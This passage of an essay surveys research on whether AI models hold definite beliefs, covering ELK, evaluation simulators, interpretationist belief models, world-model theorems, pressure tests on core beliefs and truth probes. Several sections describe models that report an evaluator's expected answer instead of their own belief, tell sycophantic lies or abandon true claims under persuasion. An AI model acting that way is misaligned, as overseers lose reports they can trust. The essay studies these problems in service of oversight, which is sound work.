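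The reply is less useful to someone who wants to apply the parity standard. A clear case can show that a method of oversight fails, but a method that passes every clear case might still miss some reasons for an output, because it can be unclear whether a piece of information was a reason. Christiano and colleagues partly address this by asking that AI systems answer only "narrow" questions, which have plain answers in human terms, such as whether people are alive and safe. They think this has a good chance of being enough to deploy powerful AI safely. They argue that something has already gone wrong if it has become debatable whether people are alive and healthy.

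A fact can still be clear when the model's knowledge of it isn't. Everyone agrees that 1 September comes before 1 October, but it's unclear whether that order affected how the model wrote the contract. We can't settle that by asking only about plain facts.

The diamond is a clear case partly because Christiano and colleagues assume for most of their report that the predictor works as a Bayes net. This is a diagram of variables in which arrows show what depends on what, with a probability for each dependence. If such a predictor forecasts tampering, some of its variables must reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues expect real predictors to be much messier and to rely partly on simple shortcuts. For example, a predictor might learn that one odd sequence of door movements usually comes before an unusually steady picture of a diamond. It would make the right forecast, and its output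 would vary with whether there has been a theft, which would lower its loss. By Christiano's definition, it would know about the theft. Many people would hesitate to agree, because nothing in the predictor would represent a thief, a theft or a missing diamond.

### Translating the network's concepts

When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In some cases the right mapping is simple and obvious. For example, a person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a variable for every point in space that records what is there. The reporter can then translate by finding the points that contain diamond and looking up which of the person's descriptions covers them.

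Other networks may have no such variables. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that predicts events from principles about how ideas spread through societies, without representing what any individual believes. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which a network's computation doesn't divide into concepts a person would recognise.

Even when there is a right translation, wrong ones may fit the evidence equally well. A predictor that guards a diamond may track what the security guard believes. A reporter that read off the guard's beliefs instead of the predictor's own would answer correctly as long as nobody fooled the guard.

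Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, analyse a related ambiguity mathematically. They want to infer what a person values from her ratings of an AI's behaviour. A person's ontology, in their terms, assigns to each course of events the strength of every feature that she cares about. She may be wrong about these strengths, so her rating of an observation o depends on the strengths she believes in:

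rating(o) = Σ (believed strength of feature i in o) × (value of feature i to her)

Suppose there are two features, the diamond being in the vault and the camera showing a diamond. The owner gives a rating of 10 when she believes both are present and 0 when she believes neither is. These ratings would fit an owner who values the diamond at 10 and the picture at 0, but they would also fit one who values the diamond at 0 and the picture at 10. Her rating when she believes the camera shows a diamond but the vault is empty would decide between them, since a 0 would mean the picture is worth nothing to her. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about the observations vary enough that adding and scaling them can produce every combination of features that could occur.

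This result applies only indirectly to what a network knows. The owner in the example has definite values, and we lack the evidence to identify them. The case of the guard's beliefs is similar, because a scene in which someone fools the guard would distinguish the two translations if we had the right answer for that scene. But sometimes there may be no right translation.

Christiano and colleagues give an example in which an AI explains flu by viruses, while its overseers have never heard of viruses and explain it by miasma, or bad air. Ten people fall ill after a party, and the overseers ask whether there was miasma in the room. Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say yes if the guests caught flu, since something real was causing the pattern that the overseers call miasma, and no if someone had poisoned the guests. They also say that the boundaries are fuzzy, and that deciding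 what the AI should say is more a philosophical problem than a machine learning one.

Suppose that mould in the ventilation made the guests ill. There was miasma in the room if the word translates as "something in the air of a place that makes people ill", but not if it translates as "an infection that spreads between people". Both translations could agree with everything the overseers have said about miasma so far. So even if the AI knows exactly what happened, there may be no fact about whether it believes there was miasma in the room.

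Overseers can often avoid the problem by asking a different question. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking an AI that thinks in terms of constantly changing physical fields whether a chair is the same one we sat on a minute ago. If someone replaced the chair piece by piece during that minute, "the same chair" may have no definite answer. But it would certainly be wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, so we should ask why it looks the same. Similarly, they note that if an AI builds a strawberry from scratch, it may be unclear whether the object counts as a strawberry, but it certainly didn't grow on a strawberry plant.

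This helps a good deal with questions about chairs and strawberries. However, the AI also has to translate its explanation, which may involve causes the overseers have no concept for. Christiano and colleagues would then accept an answer that, for example, something happened beyond the overseers' understanding, as long as the AI didn't give them the ordinary explanation. This is a much weaker requirement, and it falls short of the parity standard because the overseers learn that something unusual is going on but not what the AI knows about it.

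Christiano and colleagues hope that the right translation would be easy to recognise once we had it. They suggest that if aliens simulating our universe gave us their program, we might find the parts that correspond to everyday objects and feel our understanding "click into place". They want to replace this feeling with a procedure for checking that a translation is correct, but their report doesn't have one.

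ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes a later attempt. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, and a glider is a small pattern that moves across it, though the rules don't mention gliders. ARC tries to find out why certain outputs of a model are correlated, as two sensors might be when the same glider sets off one and then the other. It would use the same method to find "strawberry" in a model of fundamental physics. If this works, it would give us a reason to prefer one translation to another that fits the same answers, since only one of them might explain the model's predictions. It wouldn't help with the mould, where both translations describe something real. ARC has also worked on methods that use the algorithm a network has learned to estimate how often the network will behave unacceptably. These methods may not need a list of what the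 network knows.

### An impossibility theorem that assumes beliefs

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) sets the translation problem aside by assuming that an agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. It represents the agent's beliefs as a causal model, a Bayes net whose arrows run from causes to effects. In one example, an agent reads weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and its developers ask whether the sun was shining. The reports don't mention sunshine, but sunshine affects the readings, so the agent can use its causal model to guess.

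An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the agent's own best guess. In symbols, when the agent has observed o, the answer y to a question about Y is honest if and only if

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ,

where Pr_A is probability according to the agent's own causal model. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken offside call and repeats it is honest but not truthful.

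Even when an agent's probabilities are completely definite, what the definition counts as its belief depends on how we interpret the question. Suppose we ask how many cameras are broken, and the agent gives a 40% probability to none, 30% to one and 30% to two. Its best guess is zero, but the probability-weighted average is 0.9. It could also report all three probabilities, or say that it has no belief about the number, because no number has a probability above 50%. Friedl and colleagues list several such interpretations and choose the best guess.

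Their main theorem concerns agents that learn from an evaluator's feedback. Suppose a human engineer trains an agent to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and labels every training example correctly. The agent may learn to give its own best guess or the engineer's. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that gives the engineer's guess an evaluation simulator, and it corresponds to the human simulator in the SmartVault. Suppose both kinds of agent then see code that they think has a 95% chance of containing a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. The honest agent calls the code incorrect, but the simulator calls it correct because the engineer would.

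Suppose the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. By the theorem, if the training strategy doesn't distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce the simulator. Feedback on behaviour can't separate the two agents, because both get the highest score. If the evaluator instead makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, then under some further technical conditions, every agent that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator.

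The paper's title is stronger than its theorem. The theorem shows that a perfect record of evaluation in training doesn't guarantee an honest agent, but it doesn't establish how likely a dishonest one is. Real training methods may favour some agents over others that perform equally well, and developers can add such a preference, as Christiano and colleagues tried to do with their penalties. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine the network's internal workings.

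Friedl and colleagues stipulate what the agent believes in this example, so Christiano's complaint about murky cases doesn't apply, and the example isn't evidence that networks lack definite beliefs. The honest agent and the simulator can have the same causal model, with the same 95% probability of a bug, and differ only in which answer they aim to give. An investigator who could read that model would know what either agent believed, so the problem is the mildest of the three complaints, that the agent's knowledge is hidden from the developers. If there were no fact about what an agent believed, it would be neither honest nor dishonest by this definition, and better access to the network wouldn't help.

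In an appendix on AI belief, Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that no theory of belief is universally accepted and that ascribing beliefs to AI systems is controversial. Some theories identify beliefs with internal representations and others with patterns of behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues note that many would allow certain AI systems to have beliefs. They aim to use the everyday concepts precisely without claiming that AI systems have minds or consciousness. They also grant that a mismatch of concepts could make it hard even to define ELK, since it is unclear what an honest answer would be when nothing in the agent's model corresponds to what the question is about.

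That is a reasonable way to set up a theorem, but it leaves open whether any actual network has a causal model that we could call its beliefs. Friedl and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that an agent must have learned an approximately accurate causal model of its environment if it performs optimally however that environment changes. The evidence that the agent has such a model is then its choices.

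## Beliefs inferred from behaviour

We infer what other people believe from their behaviour. If a colleague hurries to the station at ten to nine, we conclude that she thinks there is a train at nine, and we are usually right. Interpretationism defines belief in terms of this kind of inference. According to interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses this definition, which it takes from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman.

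The view comes mostly from the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Davidson argued that we can make sense of a speaker only by assuming that she is largely consistent and mostly right. Dennett called this way of attributing beliefs the intentional stance and applied it to anything whose behaviour it predicts. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear, which hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps us guess what bears will do as the climate changes, regardless of what happens in their brains.

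An interpretationist starts with a record of what a system did, assumes that the system is rational, and ascribes to it the beliefs and desires that would make those actions sensible. This doesn't require examining the system's activations.

### Two unknowns

Inferring beliefs from behaviour requires inferring desires at the same time, and different pairs of beliefs and desires can fit the same action. Suppose Maria takes an umbrella to work. Carrying it annoys her by 1 unit, getting wet would annoy her by w units, and she thinks the probability of rain is p. If she is rational, she takes the umbrella when p × w is more than 1. She might think rain is 50% likely and mildly dislike getting wet (w = 3), or think it is 5% likely and hate getting wet (w = 30). The product is 1.5 in both cases, so both pairs predict that she takes the umbrella.

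We could offer Maria a bet that wins £2 if it rains and loses £1 if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking if p, her probability of rain, is more than a third, so the first Maria accepts and the second, whose p is 0.05, declines. But this assumes that money is worth the same to her whether or not it rains. If the second Maria needs a taxi whenever it rains, and a pound is then worth ten times as much to her, she accepts too, because her expected gain is 0.05 × 2 × 10 = 1 and her expected loss is only 0.95. Further observations narrow the possibilities, but interpreting each one requires some assumption about what she wants.

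The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among all possible actions satisfy certain axioms of rationality, exactly one set of beliefs fits them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that most current AI systems don't satisfy the axioms. They add that we might fit a set of beliefs even to a system that acts at random and may have learned nothing about its surroundings.

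The assumption of rationality also raises the question of whether standards of rationality apply to the system at all. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, contrast a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational, with a toaster, which is arational because standards of rationality don't apply to it. They also deny that carrying information amounts to believing, since tracks in the snow carry information about which animals came past, but the snow doesn't know about them.

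Hofweber and colleagues hold that a belief, unlike an act of imagination, is defective if it is false. In a model trained only to predict text, a false representation that improves the predictions is not defective, so they think such a model arguably has no beliefs. Further training that rewards truthful answers could give it some. If two models behaved identically in every situation but only one had been rewarded for truthfulness, Hofweber and colleagues could attribute beliefs to that one alone. An interpretationist, who attributes beliefs based on behaviour, would have to treat the two models alike.

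### Why language models are a hard case

To test a lie detector for AI, you need examples in which the model is certainly lying. A model lies only if it believes something other than what it says, so you have to know what it believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) adopt Dennett's view and describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad. If you know two of them, you can often make a reasonable guess at the third.

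They think inferring a model's beliefs from its behaviour works well in everyday use. For example, a programmer might decide that Gemini thinks her project uses one software tool when it uses another, correct this in the prompt, and try again. But they give three reasons why language models can be much harder to interpret than people or animals.

We have a good idea of what animals want, so we can work back from what they do to what they believe. Smith and colleagues mention the "four Fs" (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating), which are reasonable guesses in most situations. Nobody is sure which drives a language model has, if it has any. Smith and colleagues compare the obvious candidate, reducing its training loss, to saying that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness, which animals don't think about. An observer therefore often has to infer both a language model's beliefs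 and its desires from its actions alone.

A model's beliefs also depend on context far more than an animal's do. To find out what an animal believes, we change its situation and see whether its behaviour changes. When we describe a new situation to a language model, it may believe the description or take it as a request to play a role, as the role-play experiments of Smith and colleagues suggest. The test may then change the belief it was supposed to measure.

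It is also hard to separate what a chatbot does from what it says. The most convincing evidence that someone is lying is that she acts against her own words, for instance by telling her partner that the safe is empty and then going back for the money. A model in a plain conversation produces only text, so if it contradicts itself, we can't use its actions to work out which statement it believed. Smith and colleagues suggest studying software agents, which have more chances to act. The supply contract is an intermediate case, because the draft is text but is also the product that the firm ordered.

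Smith and colleagues expect some looseness to remain even if we could overcome these difficulties. In a footnote, they imagine someone who arrives at the office without his keycard and says that he left it at home. He could be described as believing that he left it on the bed, in the bedroom, in his coat pocket, or on a flat surface somewhere, and there may be no deeper fact about which of these he believes. They think this only limits how specific we can be about beliefs, and doesn't make them meaningless or impossible to tell apart.

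This is a mild form of the complaint that there is no fact about what a system knows. The man definitely believes that the card is at home and not on the train, but there may be no fact about whether he believes it is in his coat pocket. How much this matters for oversight depends on how fine a distinction the overseer needs. It is a fairly coarse question whether the model took the notice deadline to fall before the price announcement, but whether it took the clause to be unfair or just unusual may be as fine a question as the one about the coat pocket.

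### One number behind sixteen responses

Smolin and Wilder tested whether assuming that a model has beliefs helps predict what it will do. They used yes-or-no questions from three domains. In the first, the model is given a patient's profile from a US national health survey and asked whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it is given part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to find out who has the hidden role of werewolf, and asked whether a particular player has that role. In the third, it is given the materials of a social science experiment and asked whether one condition led to a higher average result than the other.

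The model gave 16 responses to each of 500 cases per domain. Three reported how likely the answer was to be yes: as a number, as one of five ranges, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 presented the same choice in three framings, each with thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%. For the 10% threshold, the first framing told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease, p, was at least 10%. The second said that missing a case was nine times as bad as a needless test. The third offered a bet that won nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. These are equivalent for anyone who maximises expected value, because screening or betting is worthwhile when 9p is more than 1 − p, which means that p is more than 10%.

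Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief that the answer is yes. In their formula the reported probability varies randomly around z, and the chance that the model says yes to decision j depends on z as follows:

logit Pr(yes to j) = α_j + β_j × logit(z), with β_j > 0,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The constants α and β are the same for every case, and only z changes from one case to the next. Together they fix a threshold, the value of z at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, while β controls how sharply it switches. Suppose the threshold is 10%, β is 2, and z is 20% for a certain patient. The odds at z are 1/4, which is 2.25 times the odds at the threshold, 1/9. The odds of a yes are then 2.25², or about 5 to 1, a probability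 of 84%. If β were 10, the probability would be above 99.9%.

In this formula, a higher z must always make a yes more likely. A restriction like this is essential, because if the link between z and the responses could take any form, one number could encode any behaviour and a good fit would be meaningless.

For each of nine models, Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. On the test cases, they inferred z from the three reports to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions to predict the reports. They measured how often the predictions ranked the responses correctly, where guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in these models' responses. Scores broadly followed the models' general ability, with weaker models scoring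 much lower.

They also predicted kinds of response they hadn't used for fitting. They fitted the constants on two of the three framings and predicted the third, then did the same with the three domains. Finally, they combined the two tests. For the most capable models, the predictions remained highly accurate, with ranking scores close to 1, and explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. So someone who had seen a strong model make decisions about patients could predict fairly well whether it would bet that a player was the werewolf.

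Smolin and Wilder repeated the analysis with two hidden numbers instead of one, because a model might have needed both, perhaps one for the probability it assigns to the disease and another for how ready it is to act. The predictions were nearly identical for all nine models in all three domains. A more flexible curve between z and the choices made no detectable difference either. They also found little evidence that the capable models' decisions drew on information about the true answer that z had missed.

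The best models could also report z quite well. Their answer to a single request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models have degrees of belief, but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities.

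This is good evidence that belief is a useful notion for predicting capable models. It also answers part of the complaint that nothing definite lies behind their words, since the answers to 16 differently worded prompts could have been unrelated and were not. But the design removed the difficulty about desires, because the prompts specified them, for example by telling the model to screen at 10% or to treat a missed case as nine times worse than a needless test. The bed maker's model had no such instruction about how to weigh its client's interests against the habits of suppliers' lawyers.

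The setting also gave the models no obvious reason to hide anything. A model that consistently pretended to think a patient was healthy would have produced a low and very predictive z. Each question called for a single decision between two answers, and Smolin and Wilder want to see whether the approach works for other tasks. They grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs, because z summarises behaviour and they make no claim about what inside the network corresponds to it.

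The model could also have formed its belief while answering, since every prompt asked it to reason first. To see how much the reasoning mattered, Smolin and Wilder had two of the models start reasoning about a case five separate times, then sampled five probabilities from each start. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the starts. They conclude that it will sometimes be useful to distinguish a model's beliefs in a single run from its beliefs in general.

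This limits what we could learn from the method about the supply contract. We could show the model pages 31 and 88, ask in 16 ways whether the terms are bad for the buyer, and probably find a clear z. But that would be the model's belief when asked about the clause, and it may never have formed that belief when it wrote "standard renewal clause".

### What an agent's choices determine

Smolin and Wilder show that certain models happen to behave as if they had beliefs. A group of theorems goes further, giving conditions under which a capable agent's choices must contain a model of its world. Friedl and colleagues relied on the earliest of these theorems for their impossibility result. It comes from Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) and concerns an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes.

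A network's choices can reveal what it has learned, even if it never states it. For example, suppose a treatment helps an ill patient as much as it harms a healthy one. A doctor who can't tell them apart should treat everyone if more than half are ill. We tell her that an outbreak has infected a random fraction q of her patients, and we vary q until she changes her decision. If she starts treating at q = 37.5%, she must estimate that half her patients are ill at that point. If p is her estimate of the proportion who would be ill without the outbreak, then 0.375 + 0.625 × p = 0.5, so p is 20%.

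Richens and Everitt extend this idea to networks of causes. They prove that for almost all decision problems of the kind they consider, an optimal agent's choices determine every causal link and probability among the variables that affect its performance. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the causal model recovered from its choices has errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may miss some weak causal links.

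The conditions are demanding. The agent must cope with changes to any variable in the environment and with random mixtures of such changes, though we may tell it which change has happened. Its decision must not affect the environment, which allows tasks like diagnosis but excludes most of what a robot does. We must also know its utility function, which is how much it values each outcome.

Richens and colleagues cover agents that do affect their environment. They assume an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. The agent always sees which state it is in and doesn't act at random. It can pursue goals made up of a sequence of steps, and its chance of achieving any goal of up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From its choices alone, we can then estimate the probability P that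 a given action in a given state leads to another given state, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an optimal agent (δ = 0), goals of up to 101 steps and a true probability of 0.7, the error is at most about 0.065. It shrinks as the agent becomes able to achieve longer goals.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 70% of the time. We tell the robot to push 100 times and let it choose whether to aim for the door opening at most k times or more than k times. Its first move has to show its choice, left for the first target and right for the second. A good robot moves right when k is 40 and left when k is 90. It switches when k is about 70, which tells us that a push opens the door about 70% of the time.

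An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't have to learn these probabilities, and Richens and colleagues prove that its choices may reveal nothing about them, even if it is optimal. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, however, their method recovered the probabilities accurately on average, even though the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the assumptions of the theorem behind the method.

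*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't fully see their surroundings. The agent must now achieve more than half of the best possible success rate, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two targets would achieve at least half and reveal nothing. The goals must also concern the real state of the world, because an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only what it can observe without learning the underlying probabilities. Oddly, as Cifuentes notes, an agent can achieve a goal about the real state without knowing that it has.

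These theorems are the strongest formal case that what an agent knows is definite. They hold whatever the agent's architecture or training, and two observers who applied the procedure correctly to the same agent could differ only within the stated error. However, both observers must already know what the agent is trying to do, just as someone had to supply the desires for the 16 prompts. Richens and colleagues explain that planning derives actions from a goal and a world model, other methods infer the goal from the actions and the world model, and theirs infers the world model from the actions and the goal.

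Like Friedl and colleagues, Richens and colleagues set the translation problem aside by assuming a fixed list of states that the goals refer to.

The method recovers an approximately correct model of the environment, which may differ from what the agent takes the environment to be like. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's choices encode such a model. They don't claim that the agent uses it or make deeper claims about what the agent knows. This is closer to knowledge as extractable information than to belief. Another version of the method recovers the agent's own picture of the world, including its mistakes, but for this they must assume that the agent has such a picture and acts fairly consistently with it.

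The results also depend on seeing the agent in a wide range of situations. Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each one works. The first treatment gives a good result for 40% of patients and the second for 60%, so the AI prefers the second. Some new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level, and two causal models that agree on everything observed so far differ on what the drug does. In one model, it changes the success rates to 20% and 80%, so the second treatment is still better. In the other, it changes them to 80% and 40%, so the first is better. An observer can't tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has, and so can't predict which treatment it would choose for these patients.

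We could settle this case by giving the AI such a patient, so its belief is merely hidden. But Bellot and colleagues also prove that we can't infer from an AI's behaviour alone whether it regards its own decisions as harmful or fair. This seriously limits oversight, because overseers often most want to know whether the AI thought its output would do harm.

### Arguing a model out of arithmetic

The theorems treat an agent as a fixed rule for choosing actions, so there is one set of choices to interpret. A language model's answers, however, can change during a conversation. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether any of these answers stay the same. They define core beliefs by how much else depends on them, and expect a believer to keep one even when she can't answer an argument against it. For example, someone who loses a debate with a sceptic usually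 still believes that 2 + 2 = 4.

The experiment used five propositions: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth isn't flat, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened, and that Barcelona isn't the capital of Spain. It tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, with five fresh conversations for each model and proposition. The user first denied the proposition, and the model disagreed. The user then pressed the model for up to 20 turns, arguing that it was only repeating its training data, appealing to friendship and trust, using its earlier concessions against it, and criticising its way of arguing. The user never offered evidence about the proposition itself.

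Every model eventually gave way. The October models usually did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to the relationship were enough to move all eight models. Some of the February models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these appeals and gave way only after longer philosophical argument. The usual method was to get the model to admit that it couldn't independently check its own reasoning, and then to insist that it therefore couldn't reject any particular claim.

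These results are weaker than they may sound. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way at a turn if it did so in any of the five conversations, and they don't report how often it happened. They counted suspending judgment as giving way, as well as endorsing the falsehood. They didn't put any people through the same script. They conclude only that, under the conditions they tested, these propositions didn't have the protection that core beliefs should have.

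The study is also stronger evidence that models' assertions are unstable than that models lack definite beliefs. A model that says the Earth is flat may be honestly reporting its belief, or it may believe the Earth is round and be trying to please a user who demanded a plain statement with no caveats. Sokol and colleagues told the models not to answer hypothetically and excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they grant that a model could still have been going along with the user without saying so. After GPT-4o gave in, it described a sun that circles above a flat Earth like a lamp, and they note that it could have been reasoning from a supposition here too.

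The results also don't contradict those of Smolin and Wilder, whose prompts varied the wording of a question without putting pressure on the model. An answer can be the same across 16 neutral prompts and still change after 20 turns of argument. Combining the two methods would tell us more. After a model said that the Earth was flat, we could ask it in the same conversation to plan the shortest flight from Sydney to Santiago, or to bet on what a traveller who kept heading west would find. If it still planned and bet as though the Earth were round, the pressure had probably changed only what it said about the Earth's shape.

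## Beliefs read from internal activations

If a network keeps an internal record of which statements it treats as true, and uses that record when it generates text, we could read the record and disregard the model's output. For example, if a model outputs under pressure that the Earth is flat, we may be able to check the record instead of asking more questions.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think internal activations are the better place to look for a language model's beliefs. Bets like the one we offered Maria work less well on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not want it. But we can see every number the network computes, change any of them, and restart the network from the same state as often as we like.

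There may be no such record. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece uncovers an attack by another. The program may find each of these moves through a separate search, without representing discovered attacks in general. An interpretationist could likewise say that a model has a belief that no part of the network records. So failing to find recorded beliefs wouldn't prove that a model has none, though finding them would be good evidence that it has some.

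### Contrast-consistent search

The simplest way to look for beliefs in a model's activations is to train a probe on statements that people have labelled as true or false. But the probe may learn what people think is true rather than what the model believes, and people can't label statements they are unable to check.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The method searches a network's activations for a feature that fits the logic of truth, in which exactly one of a clear statement and its negation is true. They expected few other features to behave like this, so a feature that did would probably be the network's record of truth.

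We start with a list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". We run the network on both texts and record its activations at the end of each. The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is that one follows the word "Yes" and the other follows "No". To remove this difference, we subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" activations.

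A linear probe then turns the activations for each text into a number between 0 and 1, which we read as the probability that the text is true. Call these numbers p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. Neither term uses the correct answers. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two answers of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

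To answer a question, we average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 in this example, and say yes if the average is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine whether a high number means true or false, so Burns and colleagues scored the probe under both interpretations and kept the better result.

On ten sets of questions and five of the six models tested, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average. The sixth model was left out because it had trained on most of those questions. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias toward one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time.

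In another test, they put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, hoping the model would imitate them. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. It looked as though the probe had found what the model knew rather than what it said.

### Why the loss doesn't pick out truth

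*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the loss fits arbitrary features just as well as truth. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters, a probe can output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions that have the property, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for the rest. The two outputs always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest it can be. A probe can therefore minimize the loss by answering yes to exactly those questions with an even number of letters.

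A second theorem covers probes that aren't perfectly confident. Given any probe, we can build another with the same loss that gives whatever answers we like. Wherever we want a different answer, we replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. If the two numbers used to add up to 1.1, they now add up to 0.9, and the squared error is the same. (The second term of the original loss slightly favours low probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues first made it symmetrical.)

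The theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to count letters, and training may favour some features over others. In practice, the method will tend to find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to test whether that feature was knowledge.

In one experiment, they took film reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy at classifying reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many had instead learned to identify the added word, with perfect accuracy. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes classified prompts by her opinion instead of the tone of the review.

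In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies, but it did not include her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer on companies, though they were accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. The method therefore gave different answers about what the network knows, even for the same network and the same questions.

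*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later attempt at a fix, traces the problem to the unstated assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left after we remove the difference between "Yes" and "No". The paper points out that another feature may be more prominent. Probes trained with labels did well in all of the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, and more recent work on truth probes has mostly gone back to using labels.

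### Truth directions in 2025 and 2026

A truth direction is a line in activation space along which true and false statements separate. Researchers have argued about whether a model has one such direction or many, and the evidence now suggests it has both.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgments. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind also worked well on the other four. But these probes did little better than guessing at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model had changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. They scored about 0.55, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

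A probe trained on all the kinds of statement and lie together did well on each kind, so there was a common direction that the narrower probes had missed. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have a mix of general truth directions and ones specific to particular subjects. They also found that training a model to be a chat assistant moved its representations of sycophantic lies further from those of other falsehoods. Probes trained on facts scored 0.74 on these lies in the 70-billion-parameter base model and 0.62 in the chat version.

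The result also depends on which layer the probe reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe trained on simple factual statements was almost perfect from the fourth layer onwards. But when the statements contained a negation, the same kind of probe got nearly all of them backwards in layers 4 to 10. Perhaps it was detecting that "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together, which they do with or without a "not". The problem went away in the middle layers.

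Other methods train a reader to describe the activations in words, rather than looking for a direction. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes systems in which the reader is a separate model that answers questions about the activations, and proposes instead training an extra persona inside the original model to report on them. Such powerful readers can work out a lot on their own, so the limits placed on them matter.

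Truth probes also need a statement to work on. If we gave the model a sentence about the two dates in the supply contract, a probe could show how the model judges that sentence. Like the 16 differently worded prompts, it could not show whether the model considered the matter while drafting.

### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose calling a representation belief-like to the extent that it has four properties: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They think no single property is enough. A probe might do well on any one of them even if the model believed nothing.

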